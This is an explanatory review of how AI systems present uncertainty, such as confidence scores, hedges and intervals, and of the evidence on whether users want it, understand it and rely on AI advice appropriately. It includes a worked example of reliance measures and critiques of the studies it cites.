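# AI Uncertainty Information: Whether Users Want It, Whether They Understand It, and What That Means for Overreliance

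## Terms, measures and a worked example

AI uncertainty information is anything an AI system shows its users about how likely its output is to be wrong. A skin-cancer app may print "72%" under the word "benign". A chatbot may open a reply with "I'm not sure, but", highlight the doubtful words, or decline to answer. This information is meant to help people decide which answers to accept, since a wrong answer often looks just like a right one. People overrely on a system when they follow its wrong advice and underrely on it when they reject its right advice. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors.

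Papers in this field repeatedly say that users want uncertainty information but often find it hard to understand. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024), for example, cites earlier studies for both claims. Many writers also blame this difficulty for overreliance, arguing that people misread the information and so follow advice they should have rejected.

That sounds like one finding, but it contains four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

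- People want the information. Surveys, interviews and choices between designs bear on this.
- People feel that they understand it. Researchers ask them to rate how clear it was.
- People do understand it. Only a test with right and wrong answers can show this.
- People decide better with it. Here somebody has to compare decisions made with the information and without it.

Any of these can hold while the next one fails. Someone may ask for a percentage and call it clear, but misread it as the share of sentences in the reply that are true. Someone else may explain the percentage correctly and then ignore it. The reverse can also happen, since a red warning may slow a person down and improve the decision even if the person has no idea what triggered it. Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for tests. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments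 on reliance, four of which collected ratings of how well participants understood the advice, and concluded that such impressions do not necessarily show whether people rely on an AI system appropriately.

### Forms of uncertainty information, and calibration

*U-Lens* (2026) sorts uncertainty information into numerical, graphical and verbal forms. The most common number is the confidence score, the system's estimate of how likely a particular answer is to be right. Verbal forms include hedges, which are everyday phrases that express doubt. The same message can be given in several of these forms. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) drew mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. One version carried a label of high or low, and another showed a percentage, either 85% or 30%. A third expressed the difference in the wording of the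 reply, using either "reliable sources agree" or "I can't confirm this information".

Refusing to answer also belongs on the list. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) suggests that a hedge and a numerical score from the same model may carry different information. In its experiment, strengthening a language model's internal features for words like "might" and "could" turned 30 of 82 wrong answers into "I don't know", so hedges and refusals seem to share a source. But the model's numerical scores hardly changed, and only one of 241 overconfident errors dropped below the cut-off of 5.

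Explanations and links to sources are related to uncertainty information, but they offer reasons or evidence for an answer and leave the user to work out how likely it is to be right. Experimenters often show them beside a score or in place of one. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) groups performance figures, uncertainty and explanations as things an AI system can supply along with its advice.

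A score is calibrated when it matches how often the answers given that score are right. If a system's scores are calibrated, about 72 of every 100 answers it scores at 72% are right. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so one wrong answer at 72% does not show that the score was off.

To be useful, a confidence score must be calibrated, and it must also be higher for answers that tend to be right than for answers that tend to be wrong. A system that is right 80% of the time could give every answer a score of 80%. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated, but they would not help the user tell which answers to doubt.

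### The standard experiment

Most of the controlled evidence comes from one experimental design, which researchers borrowed from older research on how people use advice from other people. A participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. In a typical study, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with a written explanation, made a final prediction, and rated their confidence again. To study uncertainty information, experimenters show it to some participants, chosen at random, and not to the rest.

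Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a design like this, with two or more steps, and 20 recruited lay people or crowd workers. The tasks vary widely. In the studies that Lai and colleagues reviewed, people predicted whether a defendant would be rearrested, whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a hotel review was fake, and which medicine would suit an imaginary alien.

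Two simple measures come out of the design. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, define them as fractions:

- Agreement is the number of final answers that match the AI's, divided by all answers.
- Switching is the number of times a participant moved to the AI's answer, divided by the cases in which the two first disagreed.

Agreement is the weaker measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that it counts people who already held the same opinion as the AI along with those who relied on it. Switching avoids that problem by excluding cases where a person's first answer already matched the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred from those cases. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right.

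Researchers look at the cases in which either the participant or the AI was right at first, but not both. The share of right advice adopted (papers call it relative AI reliance) is how often participants switched to the AI's answer when they started wrong and the AI was right. The share of wrong advice resisted (relative self-reliance) is how often participants kept their own answer when they started right and the AI was wrong.

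*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) shows why studies need to measure both how often people resist wrong advice and how often they adopt right advice. In the study, 223 dermatologists classified images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, before and after seeing AI advice. They resisted wrong advice in 487 of 569 cases (86%) but adopted right advice in only 139 of 1,384 (10%). Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point. Overreliance was a minor problem here, and most of the lost accuracy came from ignoring good advice.

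Studies also differ in what they count as overreliance. Raees and Papangelis describe an older convention that counts every wrong final answer given after wrong advice, even if the participant was already wrong before seeing the advice. The newer convention counts only participants who gave up a right answer, so the two can produce quite different rates from the same data.

Combined scores for appropriate reliance can also rise without people getting better at telling good advice from bad. If the AI is right more often than not, people who follow it a little more often, whether its advice is right or wrong, will score higher. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one kind of advice and 3.8 with another, but the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and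 wrong advice.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system and a user face 100 yes-or-no cases. The system attaches a score of 90% to 60 of its answers, and 54 of those are right. It attaches 65% to the other 40, and 26 of those are right. The score is calibrated, and the AI gets 80 right in all.

Working alone, the user gets 42 of the 60 high-score cases right (70%) and 30 of the 40 low-score cases right (75%), for a total of 72 out of 100. The AI is therefore more accurate overall, but the user is more accurate on the 40 low-score cases. Complementarity means that the person tends to be right where the AI tends to be wrong, as in this example.

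Consider four ways of using the advice.

| Policy | Right final answers | Wrong AI answers followed | Agreement | Switching | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follow | 72 | 0 | 63% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Always follow | 80 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Follow 80% of the time, whatever the score | 78.4 | 16 | 93% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Follow only the 90% scores | 84 | 6 | 83% | 55% | 71% | 71% |

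The first two columns of numbers can be calculated from the figures already given. Under the selective policy, the user follows the AI on the high-score cases and gets 54 right, and uses their own judgment on the low-score cases and gets 30 right. Under the flat policy, the user gets the AI's accuracy 80% of the time and their own 20% of the time, so the result is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 72 = 78.4.

The other columns also require assuming that, within each score group, the user's errors are independent of the AI's. In the high-score cases, the AI is then right and the user wrong 16.2 times (54 × 0.3), and the reverse happens 4.2 times (6 × 0.7). In the low-score cases, the figures are 6.5 and 10.5. The user and the AI disagree in 37.4 cases altogether, and how the user handles the advice can help or hurt only in those cases.

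A user who follows the AI at a flat rate gets between 72 and 80 answers right, whatever the rate. To do better than 80, the user has to choose which answers to follow, which the score makes possible. Choosing this way also cuts the number of wrong answers followed from 20 to 6. Agreement with the AI is a misleading way to rank the two users, because the flat follower agrees in 93% of cases and the selective follower in 83%, but the selective follower makes fewer mistakes.

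In the example, a user who never looks at the advice will still give the same wrong answer as the AI in 5.3 cases, by coincidence. Under the older convention, those cases would count as overreliance.

With 84 right answers, the pair does better than either partner alone. Researchers call this complementary performance or synergy, and it is hard to achieve. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI help did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better partner alone.

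Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, show when a human-AI team is more accurate than either partner alone. They assume that the AI is the more accurate partner and that, when the two agree, their shared answer is the final one. The team then beats both partners if and only if the human is right in more than half of the cases where the two disagree and the final answer is the human's. The selective user meets this condition, because of 17 such cases, the user is right in 10.5 and the AI in 6.5. This four-case difference equals the gain over always following the AI.

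They applied their framework to seven clinical studies and found synergy in three. They attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their own counts point at least partly to a different cause. They mostly show underreliance, which a reader worried about overreliance would miss. In the study of knee scans, the AI was right and the radiologists were initially wrong in 284 readings, and the radiologists switched to the AI's answer in only 46. When the AI was wrong and the radiologists were initially right, they kept their answer in 202 of 223 readings. In all four failures, doctors who held out against the AI were more often wrong than right.

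A calibrated score does not guarantee the gain. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that when partners each supply calibrated probabilities, any fixed rule for turning those probabilities into a yes or no can do worse than the least accurate partner, unless the rule essentially always defers to the same partner. This is because two calibrated scores do not show how the partners' errors overlap. In the worked example, the selective rule succeeds because the user is right 75% of the time on the low-score cases, which cannot be inferred from the AI's score. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about overlapping errors, and finds that across a range of forecasting tests, current models do not naturally meet the conditions for a joint gain.

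### When a perfectly understood score adds nothing

If the user instead gets only 60% of the low-score cases right (24 rather than 30), they get 66 right alone. Always following the AI still gives 80. Following it only when its score is high gives 54 + 24 = 78, which is worse than always following it.

The user does best to accept the AI's answer every time, because even a 65% chance of being right is better than 60%. The score is still calibrated and still varies, and the user may understand it perfectly, but it adds nothing because it doesn't change any decision.

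This matters for the claim that misunderstanding causes overreliance. A user who can't understand the score and falls back on the best policy without it, which is to always follow the AI, loses at most the right answers the score could have added. That is four answers in the original example (80 right instead of 84) and none in the altered one.

The limit holds only for a user who ignores the score, since someone who misreads it and acts on that reading can lose more. A user who got the scale backwards and followed only the 65% scores would end up with 68 in either version. A milder error is to apply a sensible-sounding rule where it does not fit. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) states the usual theory that people should rely on the AI when its confidence is high and use their own judgment when it is low. In the altered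 example, this rule loses two cases. The user needs to know whether the AI is more likely than they are to be right on cases of that kind, but the score gives only the AI's chance of being right.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the general form of the argument. A person who combined all the available information optimally could never do worse by seeing the AI's advice, and would gain exactly the value of the new information in it. The more the advice overlaps with what the person already knows, the smaller the gain.

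Scores may therefore fail to improve decisions in an experiment for at least two reasons. Participants may misread the scores, or they may have very little to gain from reading them correctly.

### Comparing people with an ideal reader

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to tell these apart. It compares participants with an imaginary decision-maker who sees the human's first answer, the AI's advice and the other information about the case, knows how often the human and the AI are each right in such circumstances, and always chooses the answer more likely to be right. The framework uses five quantities, shown here with the numbers from the original example and a decision-maker who sees only the score and the two answers.

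- The baseline is the better of the two fixed policies, always following the AI or never following it: 80.
- The benchmark is what the ideal reader achieves: 84.
- The value of combining the two partners is the difference: 4.
- The observed performance is what real people achieve. For the flat follower it is 78.4.
- The constrained benchmark is what the ideal reader would achieve if forced to side with the AI as often as the person did, while still free to choose the cases.

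Only disagreements count towards how often a person relies on the AI. The ideal reader sides with the AI in the 20.4 disagreements with a high score, which are 55% of all disagreements. The flat follower sides with it in 80%, or about 30 cases. An ideal reader forced to side with the AI 30 times would do so in all 20.4 high-score disagreements and about 9.5 low-score ones, where the user is more likely to be right. This reader would get 81.8 answers right.

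The flat follower's shortfall of 5.6 has two parts. Following too often accounts for 2.2 (84 minus 81.8), which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The remaining 3.4 (81.8 minus 78.4) is discrimination loss, which comes from following in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the value of combining the partners, so that experiments with different stakes can be compared.

Because of this split, reducing overreliance can make decisions worse. Suppose a warning makes the flat follower more sceptical, so that the rate of following drops from 80% to the ideal 55%, still without regard to the score. Reliance loss falls to zero. Wrong answers followed fall from 16 to about 11, which many studies would report as a success. But right final answers also fall, from 78.4 to 76.4, because the user rejects good advice as readily as bad.

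Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, a 2019 study by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The ideal reader did only marginally better than the AI alone, so the study could hardly have found complementary performance, however well people read the display. In this real counterpart of the altered example, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, according to Zhang and colleagues.

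The second reanalysis, of a study by Bansal and colleagues (2021), is more surprising. The study gave people law-school admission questions with AI advice, with and without explanations. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations hadn't helped because they made people overrely on the AI. Participants did side with the AI more often than the ideal reader would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the gap between them and the ideal reader came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions.

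The third, a 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting rearrest, compared the standard two-step design with one that showed the AI's prediction from the start. Participants who made their own prediction first came closer to the ideal rate of reliance, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad. Asking for a first answer therefore changes the behaviour being studied, and overreliance may look milder in a two-step experiment than in a product that shows its answer straight away.

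Comparing users with an ideal reader also changes what counts as a mistake. The selective user in the worked example follows six wrong answers. Each had a score of 90%, while the user's own chance of being right was 70%, so following was the right choice every time. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, under which these six count as overreliance, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the AI could be expected to do better than the user at the time. Fok and Weld prefer the second standard, and it is the fairer one for judging people. The outcome-graded count is still useful for measuring harm, since a wrong diagnosis harms the patient even when accepting it was reasonable.

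Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, similarly note that taking an umbrella after a forecast of rain is not a bad decision just because the day stays dry. They add that experimenters should call participants biased only if the participants had enough information, including how they would be scored, for a perfectly rational person to work out the best choice. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that reported flaws in human judgment, they found that 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

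## Whether people want uncertainty information: preference studies and interviews

Cao and colleagues claim that users want uncertainty information but find it hard to understand. For the first point, they cite Gaertig and Simmons (2018), *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, and Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), *Do as AI say*. For the second, they cite Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance*, and Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), *Overreliance on AI*.

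Others have since repeated the claim that people want uncertainty information but have difficulty with it. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) support the first part with one citation, to Gaertig and Simmons, and the second with one to Bussone and colleagues. They add that users often favour numbers over pictures, but their own experiment measured correct answers and workload, not preferences.

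Gaube and colleagues showed 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis attributed to either an AI system or an experienced radiologist. The physicians rated the advice, gave their own diagnosis and said how confident they were in it. The study did not measure whether they wanted uncertainty information. The claim that people prefer advice indicating uncertainty appears only in the discussion, where Gaube and colleagues cite Gaertig and Simmons's 2018 paper. Both citations for this preference therefore rest on the same set of experiments.

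Passi and Vorvoreanu reviewed about 60 papers on overreliance for Microsoft but ran no new tests. Cao and colleagues also cite the review for the broader point that users struggle to form an accurate picture of what an AI system can do and how it works. This is a different problem from misreading a confidence score, since a person can read "72%" correctly and know nothing about the system that produced it.

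The whole claim therefore rests on two original studies, one about forecasts from human advisers and the other about a handful of clinicians.

### Uncertain forecasts from human advisers

Gaertig and Simmons tested a common belief that people dislike uncertainty. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, for example, wrote that people and organisations do not want an unbiased view of uncertainty.

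They ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In the first six, people forecast that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more if they were right. Before each forecast they received advice, which the experimenters said came from a different person each time. The advice was always good, because the experimenters based it on betting markets. Participants then rated the advice, including how persuasive it was and how competent and trustworthy the adviser seemed.

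*Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post by a researcher who produces population projections, quotes experimental results at length. The experimenters separately varied how sure the adviser sounded and how certain the advice itself was.

| Wording | How participants rated it |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but …" | Lower than advice from advisers who sounded confident |
| "[The team] will probably win the game" | Lower than a flat prediction |
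| "I am X% confident that …" | The same as a flat prediction |
| A range of scores | No lower than a single number |
| "There is a 57% chance that …" | Higher than a flat prediction |
| "There is about a 57% chance that …" | Higher than a flat prediction |

People objected to an adviser who seemed unsure ("I am not sure") but not to uncertainty about the game ("There is a 57% chance"). The poor rating for "probably" fits this explanation less well, because that word also expresses uncertainty about the game. People may have found it vague, but the ratings alone can't show whether they did.

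The most cited evidence that people want uncertainty information supports using numbers, such as AI confidence scores, which resemble the wording that participants liked. It also counts against one of the most familiar chatbot hedges, "I'm not sure, but", because participants marked down that wording.

Two further studies came closer to measuring what participants wanted by having them choose between an adviser who made a flat prediction and one who gave an approximate chance. When the second adviser gave the chance, 82.4% of participants chose that adviser, compared with 16.2% when the second adviser made the flat prediction. About five in six therefore preferred the adviser who gave a chance, whether that adviser came first or second. Participants in the earlier studies were also no less likely to follow uncertain advice than certain advice.

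Participants also viewed probabilities such as 73% or 85% more favourably than figures close to 50%, according to INSEAD Knowledge. This is a problem for using scores to reduce overreliance, because the low scores are the ones that should make users stop and think. People may seem to like uncertainty information partly because high scores reassure them.

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people simply dislike uncertainty. They are weaker evidence about AI, partly because the advisers were human and partly because they were predicting events. Nobody can know in advance who will win a baseball game, so a prediction stated as certain claims more than anyone could know, and participants may have rated it lower for that reason. Many questions people ask a chatbot have an answer that somebody already knows, so a range or a percentage might look like ignorance. Rude (2023)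 raises a similar possibility in a talk on expert forecasts, asking whether the kind of uncertainty people perceive could reconcile the field's conflicting findings.

The findings conflict. In the introduction to a later paper, Gaertig and Simmons describe earlier work in which people took displays of confidence as a sign of knowledge and were more likely to choose advisers who gave more precise estimates. In some of these studies, people preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they could not easily find out who had been right, as chatbot users often cannot.

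### Confidence intervals make advice more persuasive

Gaertig and Simmons's later paper, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023), measured what people did with uncertain advice rather than what they thought of it. It reports 12 studies with 17,615 participants. In ten of them, the advice came from a statistical model, which makes those studies more relevant to AI than the 2018 experiments.

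Participants first made their own forecast, for example of the total points in an American football game. They then saw the adviser's best guess, such as 45 points. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw a confidence interval, a range with a stated chance of containing the true figure. In the football example, the model's interval was 30 to 60 points, with a stated chance of 75%. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own forecast or the adviser's for a bonus.

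The interval made people slightly more likely to choose the adviser's forecast. The effect was positive in 11 of the 12 studies and statistically significant in seven. In the largest sports study, people chose the model's forecast 33.1% of the time with an interval and 30.4% without one. In a study where people guessed the preferences of survey respondents, the share rose from 34.8% to about 41%. Two studies let people adjust their forecasts instead of choosing between two. In the one about deaths from COVID-19, participants moved 52% of the way towards the model's figure with an interval and 48% without one.

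Following the advice more often usually helped participants. In every sports study that used good advice, the adviser's guesses were more accurate than the participants' own, but people still mostly kept their own forecasts. Uncertainty information reduced this underreliance.

But the interval also made people more likely to follow bad advice. In one study, Gaertig and Simmons gave participants randomly drawn forecasts of baseball hits. The participants' own forecasts were better, yet adding an interval raised the share who chose the adviser's from 31.1% to 35.4%. Another study compared good and random advice directly. Participants followed the good advice about eight percentage points more often, but the effect of the interval did not differ measurably between the two.

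Intervals probably draw people to advice for two reasons. First, the interval seems to have made the adviser look more competent. In the study of survey respondents' preferences, participants rated identical best guesses as more accurate when an interval came with them. How often they followed the advice did not differ measurably between a narrow interval with a 75% chance and a wide one with a 95% chance. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people value the sign that an adviser has considered uncertainty, and care less about how much uncertainty there is.

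Second, people used the interval to check their own guess. In the study with random advice, showing the interval raised the rate of choosing the adviser's forecast from 45.8% to 58.8% among people whose own forecast lay outside it, but only from 26.2% to 28.0% among those whose forecast lay inside. In the COVID-19 study, people whose forecast lay inside the interval gave the model's figure less weight when they could see the interval, presumably because it showed that their own guess was reasonable.

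The second reason suggests that overreliance does not always come from misunderstanding. A participant who switched because their forecast lay outside the stated 90% range had read the interval correctly, but the experimenters had centred the range on a random number. People can therefore want uncertainty information, understand it and still follow wrong advice because of it, if the information is poor.

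The effects are small, and all participants were Americans recruited online. Gaertig and Simmons caution that people facing medical decisions may tolerate uncertainty less and prefer experts who add a clear recommendation.

### A few clinicians and an unexplained percentage

The evidence for the other half of the claim comes from a study by Bussone and colleagues of software for diagnosing balance disorders. They call the study exploratory and ran no statistical tests because the sample was so small. The exact sample size is unclear because they write that seven primary care practitioners and one nurse practitioner took part, but then count five men and two women and report results for seven people.

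None of the participants specialised in balance disorders. Each worked through invented patients, usually eight, by typing the findings into a prototype and then accepting or rejecting the diagnosis it showed. They thought aloud as they worked. The researchers had written the diagnoses in advance and made half of the eight wrong. Each diagnosis appeared with a certainty percentage, either below 30% or above 75%.

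The prototype came in two versions. Four participants saw a full explanation, which listed the medical history, symptoms and examination results behind the diagnosis. The other three saw only the examination results.

The percentage made only a slight difference. Participants accepted 21 of the 26 suggestions that had a high percentage and 18 of the 26 that had a low one. Three of the seven participants accepted every suggestion, while the other four accepted 11 of 16 with a high percentage and 8 of 16 with a low one.

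The confidence percentages in this study could not help participants tell right diagnoses from wrong ones. Two of the four diagnoses with high percentages were right, as were two of the four with low percentages, so participants who ignored the figure were no worse off. The study can show that clinicians reacted weakly to a confidence score, but not that they would have failed to benefit from an informative one.

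Overreliance was more common with the fuller explanation. Participants who saw it accepted 11 of 15 wrong suggestions, compared with 7 of 12 in the group that saw the shorter one. One of them said, "I guess this thing knows more than me." Participants who saw the shorter explanation were slightly more likely to reject right suggestions (3 of 12, compared with 1 of 13), so both groups ended up making the right decision a little under 60% of the time. Bussone and colleagues write that both groups were wrong in over half of cases, but their own counts give 22 wrong decisions out of 52. In groups this small, one unusually trusting participant could account for the difference in overreliance.

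Four participants made comments that Bussone and colleagues took as signs that they did not understand the percentage, but the comments were more sensible than that suggests. One clinician asked whether a certainty of 19% meant a 19% chance that the diagnosis was correct, which is what the researchers meant. Another asked why the certainty was so low if the system had offered no other diagnosis. A third was puzzled that the diagnoses they would agree with had the lowest figures, and was right to be, because the figures were unrelated to which diagnoses were correct.

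The study therefore shows that an unexplained and uninformative number confused some clinicians. It did not test whether they could interpret a calibrated score with a clear label.

It says more about what clinicians want. They asked what the percentage meant and where it came from, especially when it was low or surprising, and some wanted to know how the suggested diagnosis compared with the alternatives. Bussone and colleagues recommend that designers explain the figure, show how the system arrived at it and give one for every possible diagnosis. But the clinicians also asked for several things that are not uncertainty information:

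- a description of the disorder, its risk factors or a typical patient
- the findings that counted against the diagnosis
- the medical link between the findings and the diagnosis
- how much weight each finding carried
- other diagnoses to rule out, which participants asked for in about a quarter of cases.

The requested information would help a clinician check the answer, which a more precise estimate of how likely it is to be right would not do. Only one participant named the certainty figure as a reason for trusting the system. This was the clinician who had been puzzled by the figure, and they accepted all eight suggestions, including the four wrong ones.

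### Asking people about AI systems directly

Better evidence that people want uncertainty information comes from a study outside this chain of citations. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, describes a 2020 experiment by Siegling that compared AI systems that disclosed their uncertainty with systems that did not. Participants preferred the systems that disclosed it and considered them more trustworthy and valuable. When those systems failed, participants lost less trust in them and also became more aware of their limits. The experiment supports the claim about AI users directly, without relying on evidence about sports advisers.

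Evidence from open interviews is less clear. Dreslin and Baweja summarise a 2022 study by Bedué and Fritzsche, who interviewed 12 expert decision-makers about what would help them trust AI to the right degree. The main answers were access to knowledge, transparency, explainability, certification, and standards that organisations set for themselves. Uncertainty information might count as a form of transparency, but it was not itself one of the main answers. People may not think to ask for it but still welcome it when they see it.

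The main aim of Dreslin and Baweja's report is to plan interviews with analysts who assess threats from incomplete and conflicting evidence. The analysts would describe how they deal with uncertainty in their current work, then assess answers in which an AI model expresses uncertainty. As of July 2025 the interviews had not taken place, and Dreslin and Baweja considered it unclear how analysts interpret and respond to uncertainty information from AI. Analysts already deal with uncertainty in their jobs, so their wishes may differ from those of patients or casual chatbot users.

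Having to explain a forecast to others can also change what people want. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice*, written by a researcher who supplies population projections to local councils, reports that planners usually look for a single figure for each year. They know the future is uncertain, but they have to explain the projections to elected politicians, and one number is easier to explain than a range. This is one researcher's experience, and the author admits to exaggerating a little, but it describes a pressure missing from the experiments. Participants forecasting a baseball game did not have to justify their choice to anyone. A doctor who has to explain an AI system's 65% to a patient is in much the same position as the planner.

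### What stated preferences cannot show

People's stated preferences depend on the alternatives they are offered. Gaertig and Simmons compared predictions that gave a chance with predictions that did not, and Siegling's study compared a system that disclosed its uncertainty with one that did not. Uncertainty information did well in both comparisons, but neither study offered a third option, such as a list of findings against the answer or a quick way to check it. The clinicians in Bussone's study asked for that kind of help, and many users might choose it over a percentage.

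Ratings can also be a poor guide to behaviour. In the study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice lower when they believed it came from an AI system, but the label had no significant effect on the accuracy of their diagnoses. Gaube and colleagues point out that this gap between what physicians report and what they do makes AI systems harder to evaluate. Similarly, people who ask for a confidence score might not use it.

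People may not prefer the wording that best protects them from overreliance. Participants in the 2018 studies rated advisers lower for saying "I am not sure". Yet Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024), in a follow-up to the Microsoft review, list first-person expressions of uncertainty among the methods that help reduce overreliance on generative AI. These expressions may help partly because a phrase that makes an adviser seem less competent also makes people less willing to follow the advice. In the 2023 studies, by contrast, confidence intervals made advisers more persuasive even when the advice was random. A company that chose its wording based on user preferences could easily keep the confidence intervals and drop phrases like "I am not sure".

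The same intervals helped people when the advice was good, so a design's popularity is not a reason to reject it either. Passi and colleagues warn that methods for reducing overreliance can instead increase it, and recommend testing them with the particular system and users in mind.

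## Whether people understand it: comprehension tests and think-aloud studies

Some of the clinicians in Bussone's study were unsure what the certainty percentage meant. Psychologists were studying how people misread probabilities long before AI systems produced confidence scores. They worked mostly with weather forecasts and medical tests, and found several distinct kinds of error. Few studies of AI have checked as carefully what users take a score to mean.

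### A percentage of what?

A psychiatrist who prescribed Prozac used to tell patients that they had a 30–50% chance of developing a sexual problem. Many thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have a problem, and patients seemed more at ease once he put it that way. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) uses this story to introduce the reference class, the set of cases that a probability refers to, which here was the psychiatrist's patients rather than one patient's sexual encounters.

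A "30% chance of rain tomorrow" also leaves unclear what the 30% refers to. Meteorologists mean that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten. In autumn 2002, the researchers questioned 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. They asked them to pick the most and least appropriate of three readings: rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow.

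About two-thirds of the New Yorkers correctly chose the days reading. Only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did, and Europeans most often rated it the worst of the three. They preferred the reading that it would rain for 30% of the time. Some people gave other readings in their own words. Several in New York and Berlin thought that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain, and one woman in Berlin said that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

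Users could misread an AI score in similar ways. When a skin-cancer app shows "72%" under the word "benign", the number refers to all images with that label and score, but a user could take it for the share of the mole that looks harmless or the share of doctors who would agree. Some of these misreadings turn a risk into a certainty. People who took a 30% chance of rain to mean rain for 30% of the time were sure that it would rain. Similarly, a chatbot user who thinks that 72% of a reply is true expects a few false sentences and is unprepared for the whole answer to be wrong.

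The survey may overstate the confusion, though. Some people may have rejected "Rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow" because of its awkward wording rather than the idea. When respondents explained the forecast themselves, many restated it as "a 3 in 10 chance", which is not a mistake.

Misreading the forecast also made little difference to what people said they would do. The researchers asked people how high the chance of rain would have to be for them to take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average answer was 56% among those who chose the days reading, 54% for the time reading and 51% for the region reading.

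### Mistaking one probability for another

A reader can know exactly which cases a percentage covers and still think it answers a different question. The standard example is medical screening. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) asked how likely a woman is to have breast cancer if her routine mammogram is positive, and they gave the same facts as probabilities and as counts.

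| | As probabilities | As counts |
|---|---|---|
| Women who have breast cancer | 1% | 10 of every 1,000 |
| Positive results among women with cancer | 80% | 8 of those 10 |
| Positive results among women without cancer | 9.6% | 95 of the other 990 |
| Calculation | (0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) | 8 ÷ (8 + 95) |
| Chance of cancer after a positive result | 7.8% | 8 of 103, or 7.8% |

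The common mistake is to give an answer close to 80%, which is the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive, instead of the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite an earlier report in which 95 of 100 physicians put the answer between 70% and 80%.

In their own experiment, 60 students at the University of Salzburg worked through 15 problems of this kind. An answer counted as correct only if the figure was right, allowing for rounding, and the student's notes showed a sound method. With the facts laid out as in the table, students solved 16% of the problems when they saw probabilities and 46% when they saw counts. A shorter version that gave the total number of positive results directly raised these figures to 28% and 50%. Physicians also benefited from counts, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) again found a success rate of 46%.

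Counts help because they shorten the calculation. The 8 and the 95 already reflect how rare the disease is, so the reader doesn't have to account for it separately. A second experiment, with 15 students, supports this explanation. The wording "80% of women" refers to a group of people but requires the same arithmetic as "the probability is 80%", and it produced no improvement (60 correct solutions, compared with 66 for probabilities).

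This makes the screening experiments weaker support for showing AI scores as frequencies, such as "72 of 100 cases like this". A calibrated confidence score is already the result of the calculation, so the user has nothing left to combine. A frequency format can still help by naming the reference class, which was the problem in the rain survey, but there is no reason to expect this different benefit to be as large. Markus and colleagues consider the evidence that frequencies work better than ordinary probability scores inconclusive, and cite Cao and colleagues, who tried a frequency display with AI advice.

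The screening mistake is a danger when a company advertises the share of cases its system detects. If a system catches 80% of cancers and has the other figures in the table, a user who thinks a flagged scan is 80% likely to show cancer overestimates the probability by a factor of ten. This misunderstanding could lead directly to overreliance, and a score for the individual scan would prevent it.

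### Words without a fixed number

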